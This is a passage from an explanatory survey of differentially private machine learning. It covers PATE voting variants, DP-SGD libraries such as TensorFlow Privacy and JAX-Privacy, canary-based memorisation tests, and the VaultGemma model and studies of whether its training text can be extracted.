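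The other change was to stop answering every query. When teachers disagree, releasing a label uses more of the privacy budget, and the label is more likely to be wrong. Confident-GNMax adds noise to the leading class's vote count and compares the result with a threshold. If the noisy count is too low, the student gets no label and discards the input. Otherwise the mechanism runs the vote with fresh noise and releases the winner. The check uses some of the privacy budget on every query, so it adds much more noise than the vote does. On Glyph, the noise had a standard deviation of 500 votes for the check and 100 for the vote.

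Interactive-GNMax also uses the student's current predictions. It converts the student's class probabilities into hypothetical vote counts and subtracts them from the teachers' counts. If the largest difference plus noise exceeds a threshold, the student has something to learn and receives the teachers' label. If not, and the student is confident, it trains on its own prediction without querying the teachers again. An untrained student can't make useful predictions, so the researchers used Confident-GNMax for the first round and Interactive-GNMax for the second.

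| Task | Voting method | Labels released | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
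| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax, two rounds | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

On SVHN, Confident-GNMax released three times as many labels as the Laplace method at a much lower ε. On Glyph, all the students were much less accurate than a model trained on the private data, partly because they learned from few labels. Papernot and colleagues report that even 200,000 queries gave only 77% accuracy.

The ε values in the table are again exact and depend on the private data. This time the researchers also calculated values that are safe to publish. For the two-round method on Glyph, the exact value is 0.837 and the publishable value is 1.00, plus or minus noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The paper's headline claim of ε below 1.0 therefore holds only for the exact value. The researchers also chose some settings with full access to the private data, which they say makes the results "somewhat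 optimistic".

### PATE compared with DP-SGD

In their 2017 review, Abadi and colleagues, who included developers of both methods, assessed DP-SGD and PATE against principles for secure systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s. They thought neither method did well on the principle that a protection mechanism should be small and simple. DP-SGD is a short algorithm, but it alters the core training procedure of deep learning, which they compared to "open-heart surgery". Any new training technique may require a new privacy analysis, as batch normalisation did. PATE has more parts, especially when it uses a GAN, but they are separate from the training of the teachers, so a developer can change how the teachers learn without redoing the privacy proof.

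Abadi and colleagues say that one of the starting points for PATE was the principle that people should be able to understand the protection they rely on. If 100 independently trained models all label a picture a cat, even a layperson can see that the answer probably doesn't depend on any one training picture. DP-SGD has no comparably simple explanation. But this intuition doesn't cover close votes or give a value for ε, and for those PATE needs mathematics at least as difficult as DP-SGD's.

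PATE also has an advantage when one person contributes many records. Its analysis assumes that changing a single record could change a teacher completely, so the guarantee is the same even if all of that teacher's records change. If a hospital gives all of a patient's records to the same teacher, the guarantee covers the patient at the same ε. The DP-SGD guarantee for single images weakens quickly when several belong to the same person.

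Both methods tend to be less accurate on groups with few training examples. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) tested this on MNIST by keeping only 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit. PATE with 50 teachers was at least about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15. The researchers suggest that DP-SGD's noise obscures the weak signal from rare examples at every step, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise.

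The advantage disappeared on SVHN, where the 8s had half as many images as the other digits and both methods classified fewer than 5% of them correctly, worse than random guessing among ten digits. Uniyal and colleagues also varied the number of teachers and got the best results with 10. With 250 teachers on MNIST, each teacher had about two 8s, and accuracy on the 8s fell close to zero. PATE needs many teachers so that it can add a lot of noise without changing the winner, but the more teachers there are, the fewer examples of a rare group each one is trained on. Confident-GNMax could make this worse, because it leaves inputs unlabelled when the teachers disagree, and they are likely to disagree most about unusual inputs. With two datasets and one rare class in each, the study is too small to show that PATE is generally fairer.

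### Small datasets, public inputs and open-ended answers

The need for many teachers also rules out PATE for many small datasets. Papernot and colleagues expected the number of teachers to grow with the number of classes, and few organisations have anything like Glyph's 65 million examples. PATE also needs public inputs that resemble the private ones. Uniyal and colleagues point out that this is a problem for medical notes if no hospital has released any. The original voting method also requires a fixed list of possible answers.

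Pretrained models have eased the shortage of data because they can learn a task from a few examples in their input, without further training. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) describes PromptPATE, in which every teacher is the same language model prompted with different private examples. The teachers vote on labels for public texts, and some of the labelled texts then serve as the student's prompt.

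*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) also used no public inputs. It worked with models pretrained to make predictions from tables, such as records of loan applicants. Each column in a table has a known type and range, so TabPATE generated artificial rows at random within those ranges and had the teachers label them with Confident-GNMax. On five datasets with between 748 and 5,404 records, average accuracy was 71.2% at ε = 10, compared with 76.7% without privacy and 52.3% for a network trained with DP-SGD. The accuracy measure weighted all classes equally, so guessing would score about 50%. At ε = 1, TabPATE's accuracy fell to 55.6%, below the 61.3% of PromptPATE, which used real unlabelled records.

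Wahdany and colleagues also adapted the method to predict numbers, such as house prices, by averaging the teachers' predictions and adding noise. The errors were much larger than without privacy, even at ε = 10.

Generating text is harder still. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often with many reasonable choices for the next. The teachers' votes then split even when they agree about which choices are plausible. Each token also uses some of the privacy budget, so a longer text leaves less for each token, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains.

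*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reduces this splitting of votes. Suppose 512 teachers all consider the same 100 next tokens equally likely. If each teacher picks at random, every token gets about five votes, too few to release any of them safely. Hot PATE instead draws a random number u for each token from an exponential distribution and gives all the teachers the same numbers. Each teacher votes for the token with the largest p/u, where p is the probability it assigns to that token. A teacher still picks each token with its usual probability, but teachers with the same probabilities now make the same pick, so one randomly chosen token gets all 512 votes. Changing one teacher's data still changes only one vote, so the usual privacy analysis applies.

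Cohen and colleagues tested this by generating new instructions for a chatbot from a collection of about 10,000 existing ones, which they treated as private. They used 512 prompts for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, each containing ten instructions. For one half-written instruction, independent voting produced no usable next token if more than 17% of the teachers had to agree. With shared random numbers, voting still worked when 50% had to agree.

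In another test, 10,000 prompts each listed the same 100 numbers and one private number, and the model had to name a number from the list. The researchers measured the share of all votes that went to answers above a minimum vote count. The highest minimum that gave a share of 20% was 250 votes with independent voting and 2,000 with shared random numbers. The minimum is roughly inversely proportional to ε, so this suggests that sharing random numbers makes ε about eight times smaller for a single token. The test doesn't establish an ε for a whole generated text.

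## From TensorFlow Privacy to VaultGemma: the methods in use against memorisation

Google built its public software for private training around DP-SGD, which needs no public inputs and trains only one model. Radebaugh and Erlingsson announced the software, an open-source library called TensorFlow Privacy, in *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy* on 6 March 2019. It works with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. They wrote that using the library should require no expertise in privacy or its mathematics.

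Ordinary training code passes its gradients to an optimizer, which uses them to update the parameters. TensorFlow Privacy replaces the optimizer with one that first clips the gradients and adds noise. The developer supplies a separate loss for each example instead of the batch average, and chooses a clipping bound, a noise multiplier and a number of microbatches. Clipping every gradient separately is slow, so the optimizer can average the gradients within each microbatch and clip the averages instead. This is faster but tends to make the model less accurate. In a tutorial for the library, Papernot splits a batch of 256 images into 32 microbatches of eight, which leaves 32 averages to clip.

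Larger microbatches also weaken the guarantee for a single example. In a microbatch of eight, one extreme example can reverse the direction of the average, which changes the sum of the clipped gradients by up to 2C instead of C, and the same noise hides this larger change less well. In *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018), which describes the library's design, McMahan, Andrew and colleagues count the whole microbatch as the record, so an ε calculated this way is for the microbatch rather than for one image.

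Their design separates three jobs: running the training, clipping and adding noise, and calculating ε. During training, the program keeps a ledger of every random sample it draws and every noisy sum it releases. A separate accountant then calculates ε from the ledger, so a bug in the code that chooses the settings can't distort the reported value. If someone later proves a tighter bound, the developer can recalculate ε without retraining.

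The ledger also covers several releases from the same batch, such as the gradients of different layers or statistics about training. If release g has clipping bound C_g and noise with standard deviation s_g, the accountant treats them all as one release with noise multiplier

σ = 1 / √( Σ (C_g / s_g)² ).

Two releases, each with a noise multiplier of 4 (noise four times its clipping bound), together give the same privacy guarantee as one release with a noise multiplier of about 2.8.

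McMahan and colleagues acknowledged some gaps between the proof and the program. The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and nobody had yet developed a version of DP-SGD that was provably private with rounded numbers. There was also no tight analysis for shuffled data, a gap that Chua and colleagues measured six years later.

A record can also be everything one person contributed. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues clipped the combined update from each user's data and added noise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) that all the neural next-word models in Google's keyboard had user-level guarantees. They had replaced the DP-SGD variant with an algorithm called DP-FTRL because phones join training only when they are charging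 and on an unmetered connection, so the server can't sample them at random.

### Testing for memorisation

Radebaugh and Erlingsson demonstrated the library with two language models that predict text one character at a time. They trained both on financial news from the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, but used DP-SGD for only one. Both models gave high scores to more than 98% of the training sequences. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 1.13 for the ordinary model and 1.19 for the private one, about 6% worse by their estimate. These figures are presumably logarithms, since a true perplexity of 1.13 would mean the model could predict almost every character.

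The two models scored odd sentences differently. The ordinary model had in effect memorised a long string of unrelated words, a partly Polish sentence, and "my god and i know i am correct and innocent". The private model gave all three low scores. Radebaugh and Erlingsson picked these examples by hand, but they report that a full inspection showed the same pattern. Failing to learn such sentences hardly matters for financial news, but it would matter more for medical notes, where a rare sentence may describe a rare disease.

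To measure this effect they used a test from *The Secret Sharer* (2018) by Carlini, Liu and colleagues. The tester plants a random sequence, called a canary, in the training text, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they rank all the numbers that could have filled the gap by how likely the model finds them. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

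Nine random digits allow a billion possibilities, so exposure runs from 0 to about 30. A sequence that nobody planted has an exposure of at least x with probability 2⁻ˣ.

Carlini and colleagues inserted a single canary once into the Penn Treebank text and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on it. The canary ranked first among the billion possibilities. They also wrote a search algorithm that recovers such sequences without trying every possibility. In their tests, the algorithm always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. They then trained models on the emails of individual employees of the energy company Enron and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested.

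The usual remedies for overfitting didn't help. Exposure began to rise in the first epoch and peaked at about the point where the model was best at predicting new text, so stopping early would not have prevented memorisation. Carlini and colleagues could still extract canaries after penalising large parameters, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, or rounding each parameter to one of 256 values. DP-SGD was the only defence that worked:

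| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| DP-SGD | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| DP-SGD | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| DP-SGD | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | – | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An ε of a billion guarantees nothing, but the canary's exposure was only 2.8, a level that about one in seven unplanted sequences would reach by chance. Carlini and colleagues concluded that clipping with even a little noise is enough to weaken the signal from a unique example. This is encouraging for developers who can't use a small ε, but the result covers only one canary, planted once, and an attacker who sees only the model's output probabilities. A stronger attack might detect more memorisation.

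Google also ran the test on Smart Compose, a commercial product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Very rare canaries left no measurable trace, and one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Google could add clipping and noise if a test did show exposure.

### From TensorFlow Privacy to JAX-Privacy

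In June 2020, *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow* (Song and Marn, 2020) announced that membership-inference tests for classifiers had been added to TensorFlow Privacy. Version 0.9.0, released in February 2024, moved the tests into a separate package. The package index DepScope still listed 0.9.0 as the latest release in May 2026.

By then Google's newer work had moved to JAX-Privacy, a library for JAX, Google's framework for large-scale numerical computing. Google released the first version in 2022 so that outside researchers could reproduce its experiments. Balle and McKenna (2025) announced version 1.0 on 12 November 2025 in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

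JAX-Privacy also has microbatches, but it clips every example's gradient separately whatever the microbatch size, so the setting affects only speed and memory use. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a single graphics processor, private training ran at 41% to 100% of the speed of ordinary training, depending on the network. Opacus, the PyTorch library, fell to about a tenth of ordinary speed in the worst case. JAX-Privacy also offers Poisson sampling and other ways of choosing batches that have a valid privacy proof.

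McKenna and colleagues worry most about silent failures. Most programming errors make a model train badly, but an error in the privacy code can make it train better, because the model learns more from each example than it should. The library therefore includes audits. The developer plants canaries in some training runs, attacks the resulting models, and calculates the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. If this is higher than the ε from the accountant, the code or the proof must contain a mistake. A low result doesn't prove that the code is correct, because a better attack might still reveal a mistake.

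### Private fine-tuning on public data

Developers training language or image models with DP-SGD often start from a model that someone else pretrained on web data without privacy, and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive records. This can greatly improve accuracy. In the position paper *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) cite ImageNet accuracy of about 39% at ε = 8 without pretraining, and 86.8% at ε = 1 after pretraining on four billion web images.

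They object to calling the result private. DP-SGD protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised parts of the web data. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered training text word for word from OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) count this work among the first studies of memorisation in language models in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. Much of what is on the web is also sensitive. People post contact details for one purpose and don't expect them to turn up elsewhere, and some information about them was posted by somebody else. If a "private" model reveals such a person's details, its developer can only explain that their data wasn't in the dataset considered worth protecting.

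Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how useful pretraining is for sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise cats and airplanes before it sees any "private" image. Medical records may resemble nothing on the web. And the largest pretrained models don't fit on a phone, so people would have to send their private data to a company's servers to use them.

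The case for pretraining is mostly practical. In *Advancing Differential Privacy*, Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2023) cite language models that lost only a little accuracy in private fine-tuning, and tasks where good results depended on public pretraining. Pretraining can also improve privacy for the people whose data is used in fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues pretrained Google's keyboard models on public web pages, the models needed about 1,000 fewer rounds of training on users' typing to reach the same accuracy, which strengthened the privacy guarantee. This doesn't protect people whose details are in the web pages, so Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining only on carefully curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use.

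### VaultGemma

Google instead used DP-SGD for the whole of pretraining. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, a technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), describes the resulting language model and cites Tramèr and colleagues' argument as a motive. The model has one billion parameters, and Google released it for anyone to download in September 2025. The training data was the 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google had used for Gemma 2, an earlier family of open models. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because Google had built it earlier without differential privacy.

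The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. The noise multiplier was only 0.61, compared with 4 in the MNIST experiments, but 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one was used in only about four steps on average. Averaging over such a large batch also reduced the noise's standard deviation on each coordinate of the gradient to about a millionth of the clipping bound, compared with 1/150 in the MNIST experiments. If N is 12.7 billion, δ is slightly above 1/N, the limit that Abadi and colleagues recommended.

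The team chose these settings using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the announcement that the model's loss depends mainly on its size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. Private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than non-private training, according to the formulas, which predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. The developers first loaded data in uniform batches, then switched to Chua and colleagues' method of Poisson sampling, so the reported ε avoids the problem with shuffled data.

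Privacy made the model much less capable:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On HellaSwag it is clearly worse than GPT-2, from 2019. VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2, so privacy does not explain all of the performance gap between it and Gemma 3.

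The low TriviaQA score fits a later study of factual errors. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on given topics and used another language model to check each claim against the Wikipedia article. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and about 50% of those by Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters but was trained on the same data mixture. VaultGemma had probably seen these Wikipedia articles in training, yet it scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), which was trained before they existed.

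Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to test how much repetition it needed to learn them. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, whose enormous dataset makes the noise much less harmful at a given ε. But they show why private training reduces factual knowledge so much. The algorithm treats a fact that appears only a few times like a private detail.

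### Repeated passages

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed an edit distance of 10%. The same test detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They chose 14,460 passages that a model was likely to memorise. Each occurs at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there, which is not trivial. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of the passages, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model about the same size as VaultGemma. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's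 rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. Gemma 2 2B is larger than VaultGemma, and larger models generally memorise more, so some of the difference between the two may come from size rather than privacy.

Both results can be right because the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate privacy units. A random sample consists mostly of passages that occur once or a few times, for which ε is 2 or not much more. Five copies have a combined ε of up to 10, which allows the model to be 22,000 times as likely to produce a passage as it would be without them. Multiplying ε by the number of copies slightly overstates the possible effect. Che and colleagues derived the exact limit, for δ = 0, on how much k copies can raise any score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of completing a passage. For five copies at ε = 2, their formula gives 0.996, compared with 0.9999 from multiplication,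 so the correction makes little difference here.

Even so, five copies can't explain the reproduction of a passage that is impossible to guess. Without the copies, the model's chance of producing it would be practically zero, and 22,000 times that is still practically zero. The limit on that chance therefore depends on δ, which grows to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for five copies. The limit reaches about 6% at 11 copies and exceeds 100% at 13, where the general formula no longer rules anything out. The training data could easily contain 13 copies of a passage. Five was only the minimum for Diwan and colleagues' passages, and when Sinha and colleagues assembled the training data, they drew most documents fewer than three times but some up to seven times. A passage in two documents, each drawn seven times, would appear in 14 sequences.

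Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check whether, or how often, it contained their passages. The model may have completed some passages because they were predictable. But it also completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code of 40 characters, from its first half. The second half has about 10²⁴ possible values, so the model must have learned it from training data, very probably from many copies.

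Their search for personal data is much weaker evidence. They gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of {name} is", filled in with common first names, and in two cases a web search confirmed that the answer matched a real person. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. A model that combines a common name with a well-known employer will sometimes describe a real person by chance. The 200 prompts also produced at most 60 different responses, because there were only six templates and ten names, and the model's answers involved no randomness.
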